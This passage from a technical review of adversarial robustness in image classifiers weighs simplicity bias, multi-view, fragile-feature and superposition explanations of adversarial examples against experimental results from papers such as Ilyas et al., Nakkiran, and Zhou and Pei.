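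To find out which coordinates a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues shuffled some of them between data points. Shuffling the linear coordinate lowered the accuracy of several kinds of network to chance. Shuffling all the slab coordinates at once had almost no effect, even on the networks' confidence. This was still true with 249 complex features and one simple one. But networks trained without the linear coordinate learned the slabs from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy, so a lack of capacity or data had not prevented the original networks from learning them.

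The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less accurate. In another dataset, the linear coordinate could classify only 95% of the points correctly, while each 7-slab coordinate could classify all of them. The networks still used the linear coordinate and reached about 95% test accuracy.

Shah and colleagues also built MNIST-CIFAR, a dataset in which each image stacks a handwritten digit on a photograph. One class pairs the digit 0 with cars, and the other pairs the digit 1 with trucks. Four standard image classifiers relied entirely on the digit. One of the architectures, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so it could learn the neglected view.

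Their theorem covers a simpler dataset with one linear coordinate, one 3-slab coordinate and $d-2$ coordinates of pure noise. They prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer soon learns to classify new points almost perfectly, with weights on the linear coordinate that are about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as those on the slab coordinate, apart from logarithmic factors. The slab weights hardly move from their random starting values.

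In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) extended the theory to a much broader class of data, in which the coordinates are independent once the label is known. If exactly one coordinate separates the classes with a single threshold, and a few technical conditions hold, an infinitely wide network ends up using only that coordinate. They also found that networks trained on photographs, including a ten-class subset of ImageNet, depended on only a small part of the input space, although the rest contained enough information to classify the images accurately.

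Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, repeated the MNIST-CIFAR experiment with a four-layer network. The network ignored the photographs under ordinary training. Muon, a recent optimiser that gives more weight to less prominent directions in the gradient, did not remove this bias. Yunis then trained a series of networks and barred each one from using the most important weight directions of its predecessors. Later networks relied on the photographs. Swapping the cars and trucks in the test images raised their error rate above 70%, but had made no difference to the early networks.

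Blocking directions in this way didn't carry over to larger networks. Yunis trained ensembles of ten on a reduced version of ImageNet and tested their features on CIFAR-100. The features of the ensemble with blocked directions gave 30.4% accuracy, compared with 29.8% for ordinary networks that differed only in their seeds. Penalizing networks for representations that resembled those of earlier networks gave 35.7%.

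### Simplicity bias and the multi-view hypothesis

Simplicity bias supports the claim that networks stop learning once they have one sufficient view, but it conflicts with the multi-view explanation of ensembles. If one view is much easier than the rest, networks learn that view whatever their seed, and averaging them can't recover the others. Shah and colleagues found that ensembles trained on their datasets still ignored every complex feature. However, ensembles gain three to five points on CIFAR-100, so photographs probably contain some views that are similar enough in difficulty for the seed to determine which one a network learns. They may also contain harder views that every network misses, which no ensemble of ordinary networks would reveal.

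Adversarial training didn't make networks use the complex features in Shah and colleagues' datasets either. The networks became somewhat more robust, but they did so by combining several simple features. In Li and Li's model, adversarial training does make the network learn the neglected view. The results may differ because the features are hard to learn for different reasons. Li and Li's robust feature requires no more complex a function than the competing feature and is only learned more slowly, so the network learns it once the attack suppresses the competing one. The slab features in Shah and colleagues' datasets also require a more complicated function, and attacking the simple feature does nothing to make that function easier to learn.

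### Do easy and fragile coincide?

An easy view isn't necessarily fragile. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the networks are fragile because they rely on a single feature, not because that feature is unusually weak. A classifier that averaged all $d$ coordinates would withstand perturbations whose length grows with $\sqrt{d}$. With 50 coordinates, and ignoring constants, that is about seven times the length that a network using one coordinate can withstand. To fool the real network, an attacker needs to change only the linear coordinate, which is the one it uses. Shah and colleagues looked for single perturbations that fool a network on most inputs, and over 99% of each perturbation fell on the simplest feature. Different architectures had nearly the same perturbation because they had all learned the same feature, which is another possible explanation for why attacks transfer between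 networks.

In Morwani and colleagues' theorem, the easy feature is a linear coordinate, and it is more robust than the others. Their conditions put the two classes at least 2 apart on that coordinate and at most 1 apart on any other. An attacker must therefore move a point at least twice as far to fool a classifier that uses only the linear coordinate as to fool one that uses any other single coordinate. The network would still be more robust if it used all the coordinates.

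Something similar is probably true of MNIST-CIFAR. Li and Li's adversarially trained networks reached 94% robust accuracy on MNIST against perturbations of up to 0.3, but only 45% on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to about 0.03. The digit that every network uses is therefore likely to be a much more robust view than the photograph it ignores, although these figures are for the full ten-class tasks.

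In Li and Li's model, the features that are easy to learn are fragile only by assumption. In their simulation, the non-robust feature grows faster because $15 \times 1^3$ is more than $2^3$. With the exponent of 4 that Allen-Zhu and Li mostly used, the robust feature would grow slightly faster, because $2^4 = 16$ is more than 15. A second robust patch would have the same effect. Li and Li exclude such cases through their assumption about the sums, so they prove what follows if fragile features are widespread enough, but they don't prove that fragile features are that widespread.

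The best evidence on the order in which networks learn real features suggests that they learn the robust ones first. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) studies networks so wide that their training follows a fixed formula, the neural tangent kernel. The kernel measures how much a training step on one image changes the network's output for another. Its eigenvectors split the trained network's output into separate features, and the error along eigenvector $i$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda_i$ is the eigenvalue and $t$ is training time. The network therefore learns features with large eigenvalues fastest.

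Tsilivis and Kempe tested each feature as a classifier on its own, with and without a one-step attack, on MNIST and on the cars and aeroplanes of CIFAR-10. The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust in every architecture they tried. Many other features were useful but fragile, and these generally had smaller eigenvalues. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) proves that the top features of such kernels are more robust. On this account, clean training learns robust views first and then adds fragile ones, which raise accuracy but reduce robustness.

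This result is also limited, because the architecture fixes the features in advance in the kernel regime, so the winner-take-all growth in Li and Li's equations can't happen. But if robust features do come first in real networks, a shortage of them isn't the main problem. When Tsilivis and Kempe kept only the robust features of a cleanly trained kernel, they didn't get a classifier that was both accurate and robust. They conclude that adversarial training has to change the features themselves. They also tracked the kernel of an ordinary convolutional network during adversarial training. Its features changed quickly, and its top 20 eigenvalues came to account for a larger share of the total than under clean training. Tsilivis and Kempe therefore agree with Li and Li that adversarial training shifts a network towards robust features, but they disagree about which features clean training learns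 first.

In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) varied simplicity bias directly in large CLIP models by altering their activation functions or normalisation layers, then trained the models further on clean CIFAR-10 images. They measured the bias by how much more a model responds to an image's coarse content than to its fine detail. For a ResNet-50, a stronger bias raised clean accuracy from 96.0% to 96.7% and lowered accuracy under PGD from 41% to 27%. This seems to support a link between simplicity and fragility, but the attacks were probably too weak to establish one. Cleanly trained networks normally score close to zero under a thorough attack with the same perturbation budget, yet the same model kept 88% accuracy under another of the study's iterative attacks. The changes to the activation function may have altered how easily the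 attacks found adversarial examples, not how many there were.

A network can also be fragile without preferring a fragile view. In the clustered data of Li and colleagues, every view is robust on its own, and the network becomes fragile by averaging them. Li and Li's explanation also depends on real photographs containing features that predict the class but that a small perturbation can erase. Their model assumes that such features exist.

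## Are fragile features in the data or in the network?

If photographs contain fragile patterns that help predict the label, a network can use such a pattern as a view and lose it under attack. If they don't, the fragility must come from how the network processes sturdier features such as wheels, and a theory about which views it learns will explain much less.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known argument that the fragile patterns are in the data. Its main experiment is hard to explain any other way. But later work found attacks that don't use such patterns, and raised doubts about how much the patterns resemble views.

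### What makes a feature useful or robust

Ilyas and colleagues start with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. It is useful if, for some $\rho > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \geq \rho,$$

which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker picks the worst perturbation for every image, so that for some $\gamma > 0$,

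$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second, even with $\gamma = 0$.

For example, suppose $f$ is linear and the attacker can shift its value by up to 0.5 on any image. If the feature's usefulness is 0.9, an attack can lower it only to 0.4, so the feature is robust. If its usefulness is 0.3, an attack can lower it to −0.2, and the feature then points to the wrong class on average.

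A useful feature has to meet a weaker requirement than a view does. It only has to correlate with the label, so it can indicate the wrong label for many images. (*Natural Jammers* (2026) investigates whether non-robust features can mislead a network on ordinary photographs, without an attacker.) But a view can also be a set of features, so the important question is how well the fragile features classify images together.

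### Training on "robust" images

Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features from CIFAR-10. They replaced each training image with a "robust" one, made by the method that Li and Li later used for their test images. Each "robust" image started as an unrelated photograph and took the label of the training image it replaced. In principle, the only features that still predict this label are those used by the adversarially trained network from which the images were made. Ilyas and colleagues also made a "non-robust" set from a cleanly trained network.

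They then trained new networks on each set, without adversarial training, and tested them on the real test images. The attacks in this experiment limit the length of the perturbation, measured by the $\ell_2$ norm. A length of 0.5 is fairly small, since changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74.

| Training images and method | Clean accuracy | Attack of length 0.25 | Attack of length 0.5 |
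|---|---|---|---|
| Original, clean training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| "Robust", clean training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| "Non-robust", clean training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data therefore made clean training produce a somewhat robust network, but the effect is small under stronger attacks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* and measured 12.37% accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, a network trained on "robust" images had 2.0% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one.

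These low scores have two possible explanations. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are not the only source of vulnerability, so removing them from the data isn't enough. The other explanation is that the "robust" images may still contain fragile features, a problem that also affects Li and Li's test. If so, the low scores are weak evidence about where the vulnerability comes from.

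### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The other experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is much stronger evidence. It has four steps:

1. Train a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training image, and perturb the image, by a length of at most 0.5, until the network assigns it to that class.
3. Replace the image's label with the target class.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on the original test images with their correct labels.

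To a person, nearly every training image now has the wrong label. In one version of the experiment, the target class is random. In the other, it is always the next class in the list, so every picture of a cat has the label "deer". Ilyas and colleagues also used a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
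| Perturbed, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The version with a fixed target is more telling. A training image with the label "deer" contains a visible cat and a faint perturbation towards deer, and the new network can use either to predict the label. If it learns that things that look like cats are "deer", it will call the cats in the test set deer, and its test accuracy will be close to zero. Learning the faint pattern instead will help on the test set only if real photographs of deer also contain it, because the test images are unperturbed. The new network was right 43.7% of the time, so the patterns must be related to real deer.

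If the perturbation only exploited a quirk of one network, it couldn't have this effect, because the new network would have learned to look for something that real photographs don't contain.

Ilyas and colleagues also scored the network against the shifted labels. A network that had learned the visible objects would do well on these, but this one scored only 16.2%. As a control, they made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which small perturbations rarely fool. A new network trained on the resulting images scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, so it had learned the visible objects.

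The version with random targets is harder to interpret because a small perturbation can also make a robust feature slightly predictive of the new label. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature starts out unrelated to the label, so even this small shift creates a weak correlation. The same control scored 25.2% with random targets, well above the 10% expected from guessing, so this effect could account for part of the 63.3%. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discussion and Author Responses* that it can't help in the fixed version, because the feature of a dog labelled "cat" only moves from −1 to −0.9, which still indicates a dog.

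Their reply also fixes a problem in the definitions. Someone could build a non-robust feature by adding to a wheel detector some quantity that is always near zero in photographs but that an attacker can make large. The combination is useful and fragile, but all of its usefulness comes from the wheel detector. Under the revised definitions, an attack on such a feature would change the added quantity and leave the wheels unchanged, so the new network would learn to link wheels to the wrong class and fail the test.

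The size of the effect depends on the attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the fixed version and got 33.4%. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, got 33.2% with longer perturbations and 23.7% with a budget of 8/255. With the 8/255 budget, the network scored 40.4% on the shifted labels, so it relied more on the visible objects than on the faint patterns. The experiments all indicate that fragile, predictive patterns exist, but not that networks generally prefer them.

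This is good support for the premise of a multi-view explanation, because the fragile features together classify a large share of test images, even after training in which everything visible pointed to the wrong class. These features may not be limited to everyday photographs, since *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) makes the same claim about medical images. But no experiment of this kind shows how many separate views the fragile features form, or whether any one view would be enough on its own.

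### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran showed that an attacker can also fool a network without using predictive patterns. The method uses the network under attack, $f$, and ten others, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, trained on the same data with different seeds. It looks for a perturbed image that minimises

$$L\big(f(x), y_{\text{target}}\big) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L\big(f_i(x), y\big).$$

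The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other ten networks predicting the correct class. Nakkiran then tested the images on a newly trained network not used to make them, and repeated the relabelling experiment with the next class as the target.

| Attack | Fools $f$ | Fools a new network | Accuracy after relabelling, correct labels | Accuracy after relabelling, shifted labels |
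|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, length 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations almost always fooled $f$ but rarely fooled another network, and a new network trained on the perturbed images learned nothing about the real classes. Nakkiran calls these perturbations bugs, meaning faults of one particular network.

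These are unlikely to be real views that only $f$ happened to learn, though a defender of the multi-view hypothesis might suggest it. If networks from half of all seeds learned a given view, the chance that all ten other networks missed it would be about 1 in 1,000. All ten could miss a rarer view, but a new network should still be able to learn it from the relabelled images, because the hypothesis gives no reason why a view would be unlearnable from other seeds. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* tested this with random targets, so that the visible objects gave no clue to the new labels. The new network reached 11.3% accuracy, about the same as guessing.

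Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features. Each image is all black or all white, with a little noise in every pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The network was robust after one pass through the data and became fragile later, when it memorised the wrong labels.

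This might matter for the multi-view hypothesis in a way that Nakkiran doesn't discuss. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, a network also memorises the single-view training images that show only the view it missed. If this memorisation does similar damage, missing views could produce bugs even where every view is robust.

Ilyas and colleagues accept the counterexample. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to rule out bugs, only to show that fixing bugs won't be enough as long as networks also rely on fragile features. They also think the result supports their account, since networks learned nothing from the perturbations that didn't transfer to other networks.

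### How common are bugs?

Nakkiran had to search for bugs deliberately, whereas *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* estimates how often ordinary attacks produce them. It measures how much an attack changes the average output of four other networks, trained with different seeds, and divides that change by the typical difference in output between real images of the original and target classes. A score near 0 means the perturbation hardly affects the other networks' output, and a score of 1 means it changes their output as much as replacing the photograph with one of the target class.

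On a cleanly trained ResNet-50, 64.3% of successful attacks with a budget of 1/255 scored below 0.1. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. So bugs are common among very small perturbations, but at the usual budget of 8/255 nearly every attack changes something that other networks also respond to.

The two weaknesses also have different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. The average length of the perturbation needed to change the features that networks share stayed at 0.38 under this method, but adversarial training raised it to 1.61.

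A multi-view account is easy to reconcile with these results, provided that the smallest attacks have some other explanation, which means it would not explain every adversarial example.

### Do other ways of learning find the fragile features?

A person can recognise a wheel, and so can almost any system trained on pictures of cars. Li and colleagues argue that a real feature should pass this kind of test, and that fragile features don't. They compared ordinary supervised training with three methods that learn without labels:

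- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image.
- Masked image modelling hides parts of an image and trains a network to fill them in.
- Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images.

They trained a network with each method on the "robust" and "non-robust" image sets, and then trained a linear classifier on the network's internal output. They measured usefulness as the resulting accuracy divided by the accuracy from the original images. These are some of the results for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

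| Training method | "Robust" images | "Non-robust" images |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |
| Contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |

On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.791 for the "robust" images and 0.307 for the "non-robust" ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile features are shortcuts that work only for one way of learning.

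The low scores show that these methods do not pick up the fragile features, but not that the features fail to predict the class. A "non-robust" image looks like the photograph it started from, which by design has nothing to do with the label. The fragile features that go with the label are only a faint pattern in the image. Without labels, nothing trains a method to keep that pattern, so it will mostly learn about the visible photograph.

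Image classifiers learn through supervised training, so fragile views only need to be useful in that setting to explain why the classifiers are fragile. The results still count against the idea that fragile views are features like wheels and headlights, only fainter. Networks seem to pick them up when they help predict a label.

### Packing many features into few dimensions

The superposition account puts the fragility in the network. A layer with $n$ neurons can hold only $n$ directions at right angles, but it can store more than $n$ features if their directions overlap. This works because most features are absent from any one image. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples.

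Suppose that feature $i$ has direction $v_i$, of length 1, and is present with strength $a_i$. When the network reads off feature $j$, it gets

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\, \langle v_i, v_j\rangle.$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small, because few of the $a_i$ are non-zero. But an attacker can turn many features up or down slightly so that their effects add up. Per unit of perturbation, the reading of feature $j$ can change by up to $\sqrt{\sum_i \langle v_i, v_j\rangle^2}$, which is 1 if the features are at right angles. With $k$ features in $n$ dimensions, the typical (root-mean-square) value is at least $\sqrt{k/n}$, so with 100 features in 20 dimensions, an attacker could typically change a reading more than twice as much as with features at right angles.

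The attack resembles the one on dense mixtures, except that the cause here is a lack of room.

Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature appeared, because networks store more features when each one is rare. Networks that stored more features were generally more vulnerable to adversarial examples, with one exception where features settled into pairs of opposite directions. Adversarial training made the networks more robust and led them to store fewer features per dimension.

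Nobody can directly set the amount of superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis looked for indirect signs of it in ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. Sparse autoencoders, which are meant to list a network's features, reconstructed the internal outputs of robust networks more accurately, as expected if those networks store fewer features. PGD also raised the average number of active features in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351. Both findings are consistent with superposition, but also with an account based on fragile features. If adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, as *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* reports, the network has fewer features to store.

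Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, ran a cleaner test using an artificial task in which each input number is evidence for one class and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. No input is misleading or fragile, and the correct answer can be recomputed after every attack. When the network had fewer dimensions than classes, PGD found adversarial examples, and the perturbations closely matched those predicted from the overlaps (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97). When it had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

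If fragility comes from the data, a faint texture is fragile for every network that uses it. But according to Stevinson and colleagues, a feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with. Giving a network more room to represent its features should then make it more robust on the same data, as it did in their artificial task.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output, and measured how well the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation was 0.89, but clean accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16 and clean accuracy was 89.3%. Attacks still succeeded on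 the wider network, so crowding in that layer explains little of its fragility. Earlier layers may be crowded, but the experiment didn't measure them. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

A superposition account also has to explain the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. A new network that learned to label such a combination "deer" might get better at recognising real deer, but only if the combination also activated deer features in the new network. This is possible, because Stevinson and colleagues found that overlaps between classes were similar across seeds. But neither group tested this, and a predictive pattern in the photographs is still the simpler explanation.

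None of this contradicts the multi-view hypothesis, which is about the features a network learns, not how it stores them. But it would make the hypothesis less important, because a network that had learned every view could still be fragile if it had too little room for them. Learning more views might even make the crowding worse.

### Do attacks transfer between seeds?

If the views a network learns depend randomly on its seed, an attack on one network's views should often fail on another network, whereas it should nearly always succeed if all networks rely on the same fragile features. In the simplest model, each class has two equally likely views and each network learns one of them, so another network shares the attacked view half the time.

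The close match with Nakkiran's figure of 52.1% for ordinary PGD at 8/255 is probably a coincidence. The rate was 82.5% with perturbations of length 2.5, and the model doesn't predict how the rate should depend on the perturbation budget.

The scores in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* allow a better test. In the two-view model, the chance that four other networks all lack the attacked view is 1 in 16, or about 6%. If the attack also inserts a view of the target class, the chance that all four lack both views is 1 in 256. So at most about 6% of attacks should leave all four networks unaffected. At the smallest budget, the actual share was 64.3%, about ten times that limit, so most of those attacks must be bugs or something else outside the model. At 8/255, the share was 0.2%, which is consistent with either shared features or an attack that changes several views at once.

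Strong transfer also doesn't prove that the shared weakness is a fragile feature. The artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues has no fragile features, yet perturbations still transferred between networks trained from different seeds. The transfer rate was 5% when the inputs were independent, 33% when they were correlated in pairs, and 98% when a single pattern of correlations linked all the classes. The correlations forced the networks to arrange their features in the same way, so the same perturbation worked on all of them.

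Comparisons between different kinds of network are more informative. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images from one ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from those images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples, as expected if both results depend on shared features. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. The training objective therefore seems to matter more than the architecture in determining which weaknesses two networks share. The multi-view hypothesis, in which the random seed determines those weaknesses, does not particularly explain why the training objective would matter.

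### Are robust and fragile features separate?

Li and Li's model treats the robust and fragile features of a class as separate. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose that many fragile features are small parts of robust ones. For example, a network might recognise a dog by the texture of its nose, and a small perturbation can alter that texture while leaving the whole nose plainly visible.

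To test this, they trained networks on images relabelled so that only fragile features were useful, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. They then evaluated the networks on images made to contain only the features of a robust network. If those features were unrelated to the fragile ones, the networks should have done no better than chance.

With random targets, the networks scored 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and 24% to 31% on nine ImageNet classes, where chance is 11%. With fixed targets, which rule out the leak of robust features, they scored 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10 and 22% to 24% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 scores with fixed targets are barely above chance, but a network trained with fixed targets would score below chance if it had learned any visible features.

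The test has the same weakness as the earlier test with "robust" images. If those images still contain fragile features, a network trained only on fragile features could recognise the images even if fragile and robust features were unrelated. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* takes the more favourable view that fragile features remain in the images because robust features are built from them.

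Springer and colleagues also measured how much networks have in common. They made test images from the features of one network and gave them to another, cleanly trained network. It classified 58.3% correctly when the first network was also cleanly trained, and 79.9% when the first had been adversarially trained against very small perturbations. Networks therefore seem to share their robust features more than their fragile ones. (Li and Li got 92% for cleanly trained networks on similar images, so the amount of overlap depends heavily on how the images are made.)

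Their explanation is close to the multi-view hypothesis, although they don't use the term. A single robust feature, such as the shape of a dog, may come with many small clues that predict the class equally well, and each network may learn a different selection of them. This would fit the partial transfer between networks and the evidence from Jordan's 60,000 networks that any views must be numerous and finer than a car part.

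It fits less well with the idea that a network is fragile because it has learned the wrong view. If the fragile clue is part of the dog's nose, the network already uses the right part of the image but doesn't respond to the whole nose. Attacks designed on slightly robust networks support this picture. Springer and colleagues tried to make other architectures predict a particular wrong class. Attacks designed on a slightly robust network were far more successful than those designed on a cleanly trained one, which mostly failed.

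## Why might adversarial training miss views that clean training finds?

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy by several points, and neither feature purification nor Li and Li's model explains why. Zhou and Pei argue that part of the drop comes from views that adversarial training fails to learn. They combine two theories by Allen-Zhu and Li, taking the multi-view and single-view samples from one and the dense mixtures from the other.

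### Learning a second view

Suppose a network has learned to recognise cars by their wheels but not by their headlights. A fraction $\mu$ of the images are single-view samples, half showing only wheels and half only headlights. The rest show both. Zhou and Pei calculate how the average training error would change if the network also learned headlights. The error on an image is 1 minus the probability the network gives to the correct class.

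On clean images, learning the second view always helps. The network already correctly classifies every car with visible wheels, and Zhou and Pei count an error of 1 for each car that shows only headlights. Learning headlights removes those errors, so the average error falls by $\mu/2$.

Under attack, each view also brings a dense mixture, which an attacker can use to raise the score of a wrong class. The calculation needs four more quantities:

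- $a$ is the score that a learned view adds to the correct class.
- $b$ is the score that an attack on a view's full mixture adds to the strongest wrong class.
- $k_1$ and $k_2$, both between 0 and 1, are the fractions of the mixture that remain in the first and second views.

Adversarial training gradually removes the mixtures, so Zhou and Pei expect $k_1$ to be small by the time the network starts on headlights, and $k_2$ to be large. Ignoring all but the strongest wrong class, a network that detects only wheels gives an attacked car the probability $e^{a}/(e^{a}+e^{k_1 b})$. If it detects both views, the scores for both the correct and the wrong class add up. Learning headlights then raises the average error under attack if

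$$(1-\mu)\left[\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+e^{k_1 b}}-\frac{e^{2a}}{e^{2a}+e^{(k_1+k_2)b}}\right] > \frac{\mu}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+e^{k_2 b}}.$$

The left-hand side of the inequality is the increase in error on the multi-view samples, and the right-hand side is the decrease in error on the cars that show only headlights. Zhou and Pei conclude that adversarial training does not favor learning the second view when the inequality holds. They think it holds often, because most real photographs show several views.

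In the original theory, multi-view samples no longer affect what the network learns once it classifies them correctly, but here they hinder it from learning the second view.

### The worked example

Zhou and Pei illustrate the inequality with $\mu = 0.4$, $a = 1$, $b = 3$, $k_1 = 0.3$ and $k_2 = 0.8$.

| Images | Share | Error with wheels only | Error with both views | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
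| Wheels and headlights | 60% | 0.475 | 0.786 | +0.186 |
| Wheels only | 20% | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0 |
| Headlights only | 20% | 1 | 0.802 | −0.040 |

The average error under attack rises by about 0.15 if the exponent for the two mixtures together is $(0.3 + 0.8) \times 3 = 3.3$. The paper mistakenly gives this exponent as 2.9, which would make the rise about 0.10.

In this example, each view's net score under attack is $a - kb$. Wheels have a net score of $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, so they are still weak evidence for "car". Headlights have a net score of $1 - 2.4 = -1.4$, so an attacked headlight is evidence against "car" that outweighs the wheels. A second view can harm the multi-view samples only if its net score is negative, which here means a $k_2$ above one third.

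The result therefore depends heavily on $k_2$. The table keeps the other values fixed.

| $k_2$ | Effect through multi-view samples | Effect through headlights-only samples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +0.24 | −0.02 | +0.21 |
| 0.8 | +0.19 | −0.04 | +0.15 |
| 0.5 | +0.07 | −0.08 | about 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| 0 | −0.14 | −0.15 | −0.28 |

The effect of learning the second view on the error under attack changes sign when $k_2$ falls below about 0.5. If the second view were as pure as the first, learning it would lower that error by 0.12.

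One of Zhou and Pei's simplifications makes the inequality hold for fewer values of $k_2$. It assigns an error of 1 to a network that hasn't learned headlights when a car shows only headlights. That network has no evidence about the car, so with two classes it should guess and have an error of 0.5. With that change, the sign reverses at one third instead of one half.

### Clean training misses views too

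The claim that clean training learns both views has a more serious problem. Zhou and Pei start from a lemma in Allen-Zhu and Li's multi-view paper, that the network learns one of a class's two views first. But according to a theorem in the same paper, a cleanly trained network then memorises the remaining images "without learning any new features".

Zhou and Pei explicitly leave memorisation out of their calculation. Without it, a network must learn headlights to fit a car that shows nothing else, so clean training appears to learn both views. With memorisation included, clean training can reach zero error without the second view. If single networks did learn both views, an ensemble would add nothing, and the multi-view hypothesis would no longer explain the results it was designed to explain.

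The argument might still hold if single-view samples are common. The theorem assumes that they are rare, but in Zhou and Pei's example they make up 40% of the data. One car in five would then show only headlights, which might be enough for clean training to learn them. A larger $\mu$ also makes the inequality harder to satisfy, but with $k_2 = 0.8$ it holds until $\mu$ reaches about 0.76. So there could be a range in which clean training learns both views and adversarial training learns only one, though neither paper proves that this range exists.

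Networks also memorise images during adversarial training. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) notes that a network can reach almost 100% robust accuracy on its training images while doing much worse on test images. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) concludes that adversarial training fits hard examples mainly by memorising them. If networks learn one view and memorise the remaining images under both clean and adversarial training, missing views don't explain the difference in their clean accuracy.

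*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) includes memorisation in a theory of adversarial training. It follows a network's weights through training on data that include a small share of "unlearnable" samples. The network learns the learnable feature and memorises the noise in at least one unlearnable sample. Its robust training error approaches zero, while its robust test error is at least about one half. Zhou and Pei would need a similar analysis for data with two views per class.

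### What gradient descent would do

Zhou and Pei compare the error before and after the network learns headlights, but gradient descent changes the weights in small steps and can reach other states. Headlights and their mixture lie in different directions in the weights, so a training step on an attacked car with visible headlights can strengthen the response to headlights while weakening the response to the mixture. The network could then learn a fairly pure second view, which lowers the error under attack.

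By the multi-view theory's own reasoning, adversarial training might learn more views than clean training does. In the theory, a cleanly trained network misses the second view because the error on each image, which scales the image's influence on the weights, falls almost to zero. In Zhou and Pei's example, the error on an attacked multi-view sample is still 0.475 after the network has learned to detect wheels, close to the 0.5 it would have at the start of training with two classes. So 60% of the images would continue to train the network to detect headlights.

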